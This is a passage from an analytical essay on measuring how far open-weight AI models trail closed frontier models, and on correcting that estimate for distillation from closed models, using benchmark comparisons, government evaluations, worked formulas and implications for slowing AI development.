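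Relying only on the average lag of open models would be riskier, because chip supply is changing too. If Chinese developers are getting many more chips, as Lambert and Brand believe, the extra computing power could hide the loss of a teacher and make distillation look unimportant. Tighter enforcement of the chip rules could instead widen the gap and make distillation look decisive. A growing Chinese market for training data would also hide part of the loss, although in that case the developers would have found a real substitute.

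## Is the gap wider on tests that distillation should help with less?

Distillation should raise a student's scores most on the kinds of problem that its developer gave the teacher. Developers can choose questions that resemble popular public benchmarks, but they can't do this for a test they have never seen. If much of open models' standing comes from narrow skills copied from closed models, they should fall further behind on *held-out benchmarks*, which are tests with questions, and preferably types of task, that developers could not train for.

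The gap between open and closed models is months wider on several tests that distillation should help with less, but on at least one such test it isn't wider. Where the gap is wider, distillation is only one of several possible causes.

The prediction is also uncertain. Ren and colleagues raised a student model's science scores by training it on traces from a number game, so distillation can help on tests that nobody had in mind when collecting the data. Lambert expects a teacher to help most in new areas where closed models are far ahead, and many of the hardest tests are in such areas. Equal gaps on familiar and unfamiliar tests therefore wouldn't show that distillation had little effect.

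### Timing when models cross a score

The broadest comparison of public and private tests is the May 2026 LessWrong post that supplied the example of o1-preview and R1. It contains about 110 measurements across nine public and eight private benchmarks. On most benchmarks, the analysts set a threshold at every 5% of the score range. They then measured the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so.

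This example uses real release dates and invented scores. Suppose the best closed model had scored 52% on some benchmark before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and o1-preview scored 66%. It would be the first closed model past 55%, 60% and 65%, so the method would start timing how long open models took to reach each of those scores. If DeepSeek's R1 scored 63% on 20 January 2025, the times for 55% and 60% would both be 130 days, or 4.3 months. Because the same two models set both times, the method would count them as one measurement, plotted at January 2025.

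The lag at the 65% level would keep growing, but the chart would not show it until an open-weight model passed 65%. If the updated R1 of 28 May 2025 did so, the method would record a lag of 8.5 months for May. The January figure of 4.3 months would still be correct, but open-weight models would have taken twice as long to match the rest of o1-preview's advance.

Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since.

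The larger lag on private tests fits the prediction, but the similar trends in the private and public lags don't suggest a growing effect. If distillation had become much more important since early 2025 and mainly raised scores on familiar tests, the private lag should have grown relative to the public one.

The two groups of tests differ in the kind of task as well as in privacy. The public group consists largely of exam-style questions, such as those in GPQA, with some programming. The private group includes METR's long software tasks, the ARC-AGI puzzles and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Open models might be further behind on the private group's tasks even if every question were public.

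Some of the scores are questionable too. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI through their APIs reveals the puzzles to the models' developers. Both could make the private lag look too long. Few benchmarks had scores for every important model, so the analysts relied on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which crossings to trust, and overruled it only to include more. A difference of several months is probably real for these benchmarks, but the exact figures are uncertain.

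### WeirdML

WeirdML, one of the eight private benchmarks, is close to the kind of test the prediction is about. In each of its 17 tasks, a model has to build a small machine-learning system for an unusual dataset. In one task, each example is a set of 512 points on a plane. Some of the points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to tell the shapes apart from 1,000 examples.

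According to WeirdML's website, the test software runs each program for up to two minutes on a single graphics chip, then shows the model the output and the accuracy. The model gets five attempts, and the best one counts. Every model uses the same software, usually with five runs per task. The site describes six of the tasks in detail and keeps the others hidden.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reviewed the results up to the summer of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 became the first really capable open reasoning model four months after o1-preview, but neither it nor its May 2025 update matched the full version of o1. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 only roughly matched DeepSeek. By its account, open models had still not matched o1 eleven months after reasoning models first appeared, whereas Epoch AI's general index put the average lag at three months that autumn.

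Other results look better for open models. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 42.1%, according to Aigazine, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the only open-weight model to do better. Ihle, who runs the benchmark, describes a score of 43.2% as comparable to o1's. At least one open-weight model was therefore close to o1's level or above it by August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

gpt-oss's win over Kimi K2 Thinking is surprising, because gpt-oss scores 5.5 points lower on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch estimates that the two models used similar amounts of training computation, 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for gpt-oss and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi. A modest computing budget therefore doesn't prevent an open-weight model from doing fairly well on WeirdML. Unlike Kimi, gpt-oss comes from a leading closed developer, OpenAI, which has its own methods and practice tasks. But OpenAI could also have trained it on its closed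 models' full reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison whether gpt-oss did well because of those methods and tasks or because it learned from stronger models. This is also only one pair of models, and their plausible ranges on the Epoch index overlap.

### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The table shows the percentage scores used for that estimate. GPT-5.4 mini is one of OpenAI's smaller, cheaper models.

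| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions (average) | 96 | 92 | 94 | 98 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research-style problems) | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
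| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |

With each mathematics competition counted as its own test, V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on average across the first six tests and 16 points lower across the last three. It was 4 points behind GPT-5.5 on the first six and 35 points behind on the last three. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles came from a set that only a few outside organisations may have seen. CAISI built the hacking test from challenges on a university's public platform, so it isn't truly held out.

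Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap, which exaggerates the contrast between tests. Comparing odds of success is fairer. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.3 times V4 Pro's on FrontierScience, 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 times on GPQA. On each of the last three tests, they were between 4 and just over 5 times as high, so the gap there is still wider after this adjustment.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its tests in advance, so it didn't pick out the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It also ran the model on chips it rented and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so a faulty copy of the model probably doesn't explain the lower result.

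However, the difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch's four can't be attributed to private tests, because Epoch's index also places V4 Pro level with GPT-5, at 149.7 and 150.0. The lag was shorter for the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4 Pro and scored 151.4, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The pattern across CAISI's tests is better evidence for the prediction than its headline figure of eight months.

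GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same pattern as V4 Pro. It is close to the best models on the familiar tests and far behind on hacking and PortBench. This pattern may be typical of cheaper models however developers train them, or it may be typical of distilled models, since OpenAI is thought to distil its mini models from larger ones. Either way, it isn't limited to models distilled from another developer's model.

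### New questions of a familiar kind

In late 2025, a blogger compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. Models that finished training before February 2025 can't have seen the 2025 problems, and human contestants found the two exams about equally hard. Seven Chinese entries, all for open-weight models, scored an average of 13.7 points lower on the 2025 exam, a relative drop of 21%. Twelve closed Western models scored an average of 4.5 points lower, a drop of 10%.

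Random variation could produce a difference this large about one time in eleven. Two other organisations' scores, which included more weak models, showed smaller differences (19% against 16%, and 11.2% against 10.8%). The individual results are noisy too. The two entries for Kimi K2 scored within 0.3 points of each other on the 2024 exam, but one fell by 12 points and the other by 20. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only 2 points, less than most of the Western models.

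Even a clear difference would be poor evidence about distillation. Guha and colleagues trained a student model on a teacher's mathematics traces, and its score on AIME 2025 rose by 45 points, so a good teacher helps with new problems of this kind. A fall in scores from one year's exam to the next seems more likely to come from training on the older questions or close copies of them. The blogger guessed that Chinese models were really about twelve months behind, but didn't consider distillation a major reason.

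### Kimi K3 on physics, hacking and office work

More recent tests give a less consistent picture. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that K3 was within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA (93.5% against 94.1%) but well behind it on CritPt (23.4% against 32.3%), a set of unpublished, research-level physics problems. That looks like the predicted pattern. However, on CritPt K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was only seven weeks older.

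Errors in the tests complicate the comparison. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the questions, reference answers and grading of six benchmarks. Most of the apparent model mistakes they examined were due to faults in the benchmarks. The table gives scores in per cent before and after the corrections for the three tests on which they also ran open models. CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, and HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

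| Model | CritPt | CMT-Benchmark | HLE-Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 → 87.5 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 47.3 → 78.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 47.0 → 75.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4 → 66.7 | 61.5 → 84.2 | 47.0 → 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7 → 54.6 | 50.5 → 78.1 | 41.0 → 64.9 |

Wrong answer keys can hide real differences between models, because a better model gets no credit for being right. Before the answer keys were corrected, Kimi K3 was level with Sol on CMT-Benchmark and HLE-Physics. Afterwards, it was 3 points behind on CMT-Benchmark and 6 points behind on HLE-Physics. On CritPt, its deficit grew from 9 points to 21.

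The HLE-Physics result may be biased in Sol's favour. To save work, Ansari and colleagues checked only questions on which all of Sol's attempts had failed in an earlier run, then removed the flawed ones. They didn't select CritPt problems this way, but they checked only 56 of the 70 and kept 54. The original CritPt scores also came from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that runs the test without the software tools Sol and K3 had in the corrected version. The low scores on the original CritPt are therefore a poor guide to how well models do physics and how far apart they are. The highest of these scores so far is 35.7%, from Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*.

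K3's clearest shortfall is in hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government institutes, used ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

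The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this result. But ExploitBench is a public benchmark, so secrecy can't account for the wide gap there. Other hacking tests show a smaller lag. On CyScenarioBench, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models first succeeded in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 had reached the same threshold by July. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, the British institute had earlier estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind on narrow hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

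AA-Briefcase, a new and demanding test of office work, contradicts the prediction. Models get thousands of input files and must produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Only Artificial Analysis has the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second with a rating of 1543, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 1574. Fable 5 was five weeks old, so K3 was little more than a month behind on this test.

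These results suggest that the gap depends less on whether a test's questions are secret than on whether the developer trained its model for that type of work. Moonshot has put a lot of effort into office tasks and may have put much less into writing software exploits. Some of that training could have used a closed model's outputs, but it could also have used practice tasks that Moonshot bought or built.

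### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

Tuning to public benchmarks would produce much the same pattern as distillation. A developer might leave test questions in its training data by accident, write practice problems that closely resemble them, or release whichever version of a model scores best. All of these raise public scores more than they raise underlying ability, and none requires training on another model's outputs. The LessWrong analysts interpret their result as a sign of such tuning, and suspect that the gap on real work is even wider.

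One way to check is to compare results on WeirdML's six published tasks with results on its hidden tasks, which have the same format. If open models trail by more on the hidden tasks, and the two sets are otherwise equally demanding, tuning to the published tasks is the likely reason. If they trail equally on both, the cause is the type of task. Neither result would settle what role distillation plays, because developers can use a teacher model for tuning, as Gudibande and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

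A developer with limited computation could also end up with a model that scores well on popular tests but is weaker elsewhere, if it used that computation on the most visible skills. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train V4 Pro. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5, which has the same index score, is nearly seven times as high. To separate this cause from distillation, researchers would need to compare several models trained with similar amounts of computation, some with a closed teacher and some without. If all did equally badly on private tests, computation would be the better explanation.

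Closed developers also have more varied practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and more business customers whose use shows them where their models fail. If open models are worse at writing exploits, for example, because their developers lack practice tasks, the gap in that skill should shrink once anyone can buy suitable tasks, even for developers who have lost access to closed models' outputs. If only the developers who still have that access catch up, the access probably matters more than the tasks.

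Smaller models store fewer facts, which could hurt them on obscure questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy on a test of factual recall rose from 33% for Moonshot's K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, to 46% for K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Missing knowledge should matter less when models can look things up. On Humanity's Last Exam, K3 trailed Fable 5 by 9.8 points without tools and by 7.0 with them, so missing knowledge may account for part of that gap. It is a poor explanation for the gaps on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, which require few obscure facts.

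Owners of private benchmarks also often test another company's copy of an open-weight model instead of using the Chinese developer's own service, to keep the developer from seeing the questions. Some of these copies perform worse than the original, and the fault can be hard to find. Worse copies would lower open models' scores on private tests in particular. CAISI's results for V4 Pro are more convincing than most because CAISI ran the model itself and checked the set-up.

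The software that connects a model to its tools can matter just as much. On WeirdML, letting models work as agents added 11.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but 3.3 for GPT-5.5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns that K3 becomes unstable if the software doesn't return its earlier reasoning to it. Ansari and colleagues ran K3 in Codex, which OpenAI designed for its own models, so the software could account for part of K3's deficit in physics. Evaluators could check this by running each model in several kinds of software and comparing the models' best results.

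The most direct test of distillation's effect would compare models with equal public scores but different exposure to closed models' outputs. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 are an obvious pair because they are similar in size and in SWE-Bench Pro scores, although nobody has confirmed that Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's outputs. CAISI could run both on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. If Kimi did much worse than MAI-Thinking-1, that would be evidence that distillation had raised Kimi's public scores more than its general ability. If both fell equally far behind the leading models, the cause would more likely be something that trailing developers share, such as less experience or fewer practice tasks.

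A lab could remove the remaining differences between the companies by starting with two copies of one large base model. It would train one copy on a closed model's reasoning and the other by reinforcement learning alone, stop when they reached the same score on public tests, and then compare them on private tests. Chu and colleagues' card-game experiment suggests that the distilled copy would do worse, but Ren and colleagues' longer training runs suggest that it might not. Both teams used models far smaller than Kimi K3.

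## How can a gap estimate be corrected for distillation?

There is no standard way to correct a gap estimate for distillation, and public claims about the size of the correction are imprecise. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* says that without distillation America's lead "might be far larger than seven months", but it doesn't estimate how much larger. Anthropic says the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting now against both distillation and the evasion of chip export controls. This forecast covers the combined future effect of two policies that Anthropic supports, so it doesn't show how much distillation has already narrowed the gap.

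An analyst can still roughly correct a gap estimate in several ways, all of which try to estimate the no-teacher lag. This is the lag that would exist if open developers had never trained on closed models' outputs. Estimating the method gap would also require correcting for the difference in computing power.

### Leaving out exposed models

The simplest correction is to recalculate the open-weight record without the models that trained on closed models' outputs. This assumes that the analyst knows which models those are and that the developers of the remaining models are otherwise as capable as those of the excluded ones.

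The result depends heavily on which models the analyst excludes. On 28 May 2026, the last day of Epoch AI's estimate, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, with an index score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so the lag was just over six months by the strict rule. Excluding only the versions publicly named as students, such as Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, doesn't change the lag, because Kimi K2.6 isn't one of them.

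If the analyst excludes every model from the seven developers that Anthropic has accused, the best open-weight model left may be OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with a score of 140.8. The lag would then be nearly sixteen months or more, because o3-mini had passed that score by 31 January 2025.

Sixteen months is almost certainly too long. By May 2026, gpt-oss was almost ten months old, and it is much smaller than Kimi K2.6. Excluding the accused developers also removes the effects of their researchers, chips and reinforcement learning, not just the effect of distillation. Distillation among the remaining models would instead make the estimate too short. They may have been exposed to closed models' outputs without anyone knowing, or indirectly, as Inkling may have been through Kimi K2.5. Even gpt-oss may have learned from OpenAI's own closed models.

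### Giving more weight to held-out benchmarks

An analyst could fit the Epoch Capabilities Index twice, once to public benchmarks and once to private ones. Fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in each fit, as Epoch does, would put the two versions on a common scale. If an open-weight model scored 155 on the public version and 151 on the private one, 4 points of its public score would not carry over to private tests. Those 4 points equal about three and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

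This correction assumes that distillation raises scores on public tests but not on private ones. The correction is too small if distillation also raises private scores, as the experiments with reasoning traces suggest it can, and too large if open-weight models do worse on private tests for other reasons, such as tuning to public benchmarks. The LessWrong analysis found lags about four months longer on private tests than on public ones, but for these reasons that difference can't simply be added to the measured lag.

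A narrower version of this method compares scores on successive years of the same exam. In gleech's comparison, Chinese models kept 79% of their 2024 AIME score on the 2025 exam, and Western models kept 90%. An analyst could therefore multiply Chinese models' scores on older exams by 0.79/0.90, or about 0.88, but that would mostly correct for training on the old questions rather than for distillation.

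Either version is imprecise because there are few private benchmarks. The index can move by several points when the mix of tests changes, as it did for Kimi K3. scaling01 first estimated K3's score at 158.3 by converting the model's result on another index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. When more benchmark results arrived, a direct calculation gave 155.5. Epoch's own figure in September was 157.3. The first two estimates differ by 2.8 points, equivalent to more than two months of frontier progress, so a correction of that size based on a handful of private tests could easily be noise.

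### Training with and without a teacher

The most direct method is to train the same model with and without a closed model's outputs. Nobody is likely to pay for this at the scale of Kimi K3, but a lab could do it with smaller models of several sizes and extrapolate.

The researchers should give the second copy whatever a real developer would have bought instead of the teacher's data, so that they don't exaggerate the effect. This could be more reinforcement learning or expert-written examples. If they gave the second copy an open-weight model's answers, they would measure only the advantage of a closed teacher over an open one.

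Researchers would also have to train both copies to the end, including reinforcement learning. If they compared the copies after only the first fine-tuning, they would attribute gains to the teacher that later reinforcement learning might have produced anyway.

The remaining assumption is that results from small models also hold for large ones. Small models struggle to learn reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, which makes a teacher look more important than it would be for a large model. But stronger base models learn more from the same traces, which makes the teacher look less important in small models. Testing several sizes would help show which effect is larger. In an invented example, the teacher adds 12 index points at 8 billion parameters, 6 at 32 billion and 3 at 128 billion. If the benefit kept halving with each fourfold increase in size, it would be about 1 point at a trillion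 parameters, and an estimate based only on the smallest model would be about 11 points too high.

### Regression on exposure

A regression would use the models that already exist. The analyst would collect each model's index score, release date, training computation and exposure, then fit an equation such as

$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{date} + c \times \ln(\text{computation}) + \gamma \times \text{exposure} + \text{error}$$

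The coefficient $\gamma$ estimates how many points each unit of exposure adds to a model's score. Multiplying $\gamma$ by a model's exposure gives the number of points to subtract from its score. Dividing those points by the frontier's pace, in points per month, converts them to months.

The main obstacle is measuring the exposure variable. The only figures that cover several developers are Anthropic's counts of exchanges, which don't show what was used in training. The totals are also approximate, since SCSP gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges for four companies, but the minimums it lists for them add up to 45.35 million. Random errors in measuring exposure would usually pull $\gamma$ towards zero and make distillation look less important than it is.

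Two models from late 2025 illustrate the difficulty. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November, and DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December. Epoch AI estimates that both took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anthropic's February count attributed about 23 times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek's model scored 146.5 and Moonshot's scored 145.6. The 0.9-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, and some of Moonshot's exchanges may have come too late for K2 Thinking, so this pair is not good evidence that exposure lowers scores.

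Developers also choose how much to distil. If those with weaker data or fewer chips do it more, these disadvantages will hide some of the benefit, and $\gamma$ will be too low. If the most ambitious developers do it more, $\gamma$ will be too high. With only seven accused developers, an analyst can't control for many such differences. Following the same developers before and after they lose access would remove the effect of differences that stay constant over time.

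### Converting saved computation into months

The remaining method converts the compute multiplier $m$ into months with the formula already used for Epoch's estimate. Deriving the formula shows which growth rate belongs in it. Without a teacher, an open developer would fall back by a factor of $m$ in effective computation. If closed developers' effective computation grows by a factor of $G$ each year, then $t$ months ago it was smaller by a factor of $G^{t/12}$. The time that corresponds to a factor of $m$ is therefore given by

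$$G^{t/12} = m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = 12 \times \frac{\ln m}{\ln G}$$

and

$$\text{no-teacher lag} = \text{measured lag} + 12 \times \frac{\ln m}{\ln G}$$

This formula uses the growth rate of closed developers' effective computation because it measures the lag against their past models. It also gives the extra time an open developer would need to catch up, but only if that developer's effective computation grows equally fast.

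The table adds the correction to Epoch's headline lag of four months. Starting from its stricter six-month figure would raise every entry by two.

| Growth in effective computation per year | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 3$ | $m = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4.0 months | 10.0 | 13.5 | 17.9 |
| 10 times | 4.0 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 12.4 |
| 30 times | 4.0 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

The faster the frontier moves, the less time a given saving corresponds to. None of these growth rates is measured, and estimates of training computation leave a wide range. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023 and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ in August 2025, which implies growth by a factor of 1.6 a year. Comparing GPT-4 with xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, gives a factor of 3.9 a year. Epoch labels its estimates for both newer models speculative.

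Neither figure includes improvements in methods. With the lower figure, methods would have to become about six times as efficient every year for $G$ to be 10, and 2.5 times as efficient for $G$ to be 4. With the higher figure, they would have to become a little over 2.5 times as efficient every year for $G$ to be 10.

It would be a mistake to estimate those improvements from open-weight models that reach an older closed model's level with less computation. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5's index score about eight months later, apparently with a seventh of the computation. If distillation produced part of that saving, counting all of it as general progress would make $G$ too high and the correction too small.

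Known differences in computing power offer a rough check on $m$. Suppose $G$ is 10 and open and closed developers have equally good methods. Epoch AI's figure of a tenfold difference in computing power would then put open developers twelve months behind. A four-month lag corresponds to only a 2.2-fold shortfall, so open developers would have to be making up the remaining factor of 4.6 in some other way.

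Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. That would explain a lag of 6.5 months, and open developers would have to make up a factor of only 1.6. In both cases, the factor includes the effects of distillation and of anything else that helps followers more than leaders. If open developers use worse methods, however, they have more to make up, and $m$ could be larger.

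### Why one stage or benchmark is not enough

A multiplier $m$ taken from one benchmark can give an absurd correction. With a $G$ of 10, the hundredfold saving that DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models appeared to show on MATH would add 24 months to the measured lag. A threefold saving, which is closer to the same models' result on GPQA, would add less than six months. Because the measured lag comes from a broad index, $m$ should come from a similarly broad set of tests.

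A multiplier from one stage of training has a different problem. Suppose a stage takes a share $s$ of a model's total training computation, and a teacher makes that stage $k$ times cheaper. If the other stages cost the same as before, the multiplier for the whole model is

$$m = \frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}$$

If the stage takes 10% of the computation and a teacher cuts that to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 91, so $m$ is 1.1 instead of 10. With a $G$ of 10, the correction is half a month instead of a year.

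The calculation assumes that the developer could have completed the stage without a teacher by using more computation. If it didn't know how, no realistic amount of computation would replace the teacher, and the true multiplier could be very large. The multiplier may also differ between models. Epoch AI's severalfold saving comes mainly from small student models, so applying it to Kimi K3 probably overestimates the lag.

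### The release-date test

A student model can't have learned from a closed model released after the student's developer had fixed its training data. Comparing these dates limits which closed models could have been teachers and how much of the student's performance imitation could explain, but it doesn't produce a corrected lag.

Lambert uses this test to argue that Claude Fable 5 probably did not influence Kimi K3 as a teacher. The table lists closed models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in the months before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Dates for the last three come from scaling01, and the index scores come from Epoch's May 2026 data.

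| Possible teacher | Released in 2026 | Days before Kimi K3 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 161 | 155.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 147 | 156.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 133 | 157.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 91 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 84 | 159.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 49 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 37 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7 | – |

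If a new training run takes three months, as Epoch's essay assumes, Opus 4.7 was just early enough to contribute to the whole run, and the models below it in the table were too late. The remaining teachers scored between 155 and 158, and K3 scored 157.3. A perfect imitation of Opus 4.7 would have scored about a point lower than K3 did. That difference is well within the uncertainty, but a student this close to its best available teachers must have either copied them almost completely or got much of its ability in other ways.

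In the second case, the no-teacher lag could still be long, so the release-date test can't put an upper limit on the correction. It does rule out Fable 5's abilities as an explanation for K3's score.

The three-month limit is also approximate, because developers finalize the data for different training stages at different times. Pretraining data has to be ready early, but a team can add fine-tuning examples much later. Opus 4.8 came out seven weeks before K3, so Moonshot could conceivably have used its outputs in a late round of fine-tuning. It is possible, though improbable, that Moonshot used Fable 5's outputs too.

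Chris McGuire reported in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion that the White House has accused Moonshot of training K3 on data illicitly obtained from leading American developers and of using banned American chips in Thailand. The accusation about data is compatible with Lambert's argument, since the data could have come from older models. The accusation about chips, if true, would complicate any correction for distillation, because the extra chips could also have raised K3's score.

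The America First Policy Institute says Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind since early 2025, and that a regular cycle from distillation to release explains this better than independent innovation does. But a constant shortage of computing power would also produce a steady lag. Epoch AI weakly favours that explanation, guessing that neither the computing gap nor the capability gap has changed much.

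scaling01 looked instead for an unusual acceleration that might date the start of large-scale distillation. On Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. scaling01 didn't consider this a good estimate. The faster progress could also reflect training aimed at the index's tests, or the choice to look at the two fastest-growing Chinese developers.

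### What would happen if American developers slowed down?

Some people want a gap estimate to judge whether American companies could safely slow down AI development. Parrack calls this *pacing*, and defines it as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power and move much of it from capability research to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, by a year.

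In a November post in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) argued from the size of the current gap that the United States could slow down for, say, a month without losing its lead. That argument is sound for a month-long slowdown if followers keep improving at their usual pace. Even if closed developers stopped completely for that month, a six-month lead would shrink to about five months, whether or not distillation had a large effect.

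tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that, for longer periods, planners need to know what the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American developers slowed down without a deal with China, rather than what it is now. That depends on which of the Chinese developers' advantages would continue. They would still have computing power, researchers and data at home, but they might benefit less from distilling American models if there were fewer new models to distil, or if companies used the extra time to protect them. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation partly because it is comparatively easy to fix.

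The no-teacher lag estimates how far open models would trail closed ones if they had never had closed teachers and closed developers had moved at full speed. It doesn't predict the gap during a slowdown, when closed developers move more slowly, existing teachers may remain available, and open developers keep what they have already learned.

The formula for the measured lag can show the difference. This example reuses the two cases from the earlier one on lost access, in which distillation covers either two-thirds or one-fifth of the distance to a three-month-old teacher. Here, closed developers progress at half their former pace for a year, while open developers' own methods keep improving at the old rate. The table measures the gap in months of progress at the full pace.

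| | Distillation covers two-thirds | Distillation covers one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No-teacher lag before the slowdown | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| Gap before the slowdown | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gap after a year, if distillation continues | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Gap after a year, if access ends at the start | 6.0 | 0.8 |

In the first case, stopping distillation would preserve the whole six-month lead through a year at half pace. In the second, it would make almost no difference, because open developers would nearly catch up using their own methods. A planner who used the no-teacher lag as a forecast would wrongly expect a gap of 12 months in the first case and nearly 7 in the second.

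The example also shows a problem with measuring the gap in calendar months during a slowdown. In the first case with continued distillation, the gap in ability halves, but the frontier is also moving at half speed, so the measured lag stays at six months even though open-weight models are catching up. Measuring the gap in index points would show the change.

Assuming that open developers would keep their old pace may be too pessimistic for the planner, because open developers would slow down too if they depend on copying methods that closed developers discover. The assumption could also be too optimistic, since theft of a model's parameters could close the gap at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close much or all of it overnight by distilling models, stealing parameters or copying algorithmic secrets.

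Parrack nonetheless thinks the risk of pacing looks acceptable, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. American developers could cut their research and still devote more computing power to it than their Chinese rivals. That would make a slowdown to half pace less dangerous than the example suggests, provided the computing advantage lasts and speeds up research. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage might make research only 1.9 times as fast.

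### What an estimate should report

A published estimate should give the uncorrected lag first and state which question it answers. If the estimate is for a planned slowdown, it should also state how fast each side is assumed to improve and whether distillation is assumed to continue.

The choice of benchmarks can matter as much as the correction. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's index and 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. scaling01 attributes much of the difference to agent tasks and short programming problems, which together make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by weight.

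The estimate should also specify the release date and the rule for deciding when two models are level, because the figure isn't useful without them. By Raschka's count, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters came out on 4 November, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. A reply to Abu Baker counted from 23 October and used Epoch's index, on which GPT-5.5 Pro had passed K3.1 Pro's score six months earlier.

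scaling01's estimate for K3 on Epoch's index is a good model for handling releases that don't line up exactly. K3's score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released 161 days earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days earlier. scaling01 reported both ends, 4.4 and 5.3 months, together with 6.1 months from fitted trend lines. This is a range for one model. Epoch AI's range of 4 to 14 months between American and Chinese models describes how much the lag has varied since 2023, so it shouldn't serve as the margin of error for a current estimate.

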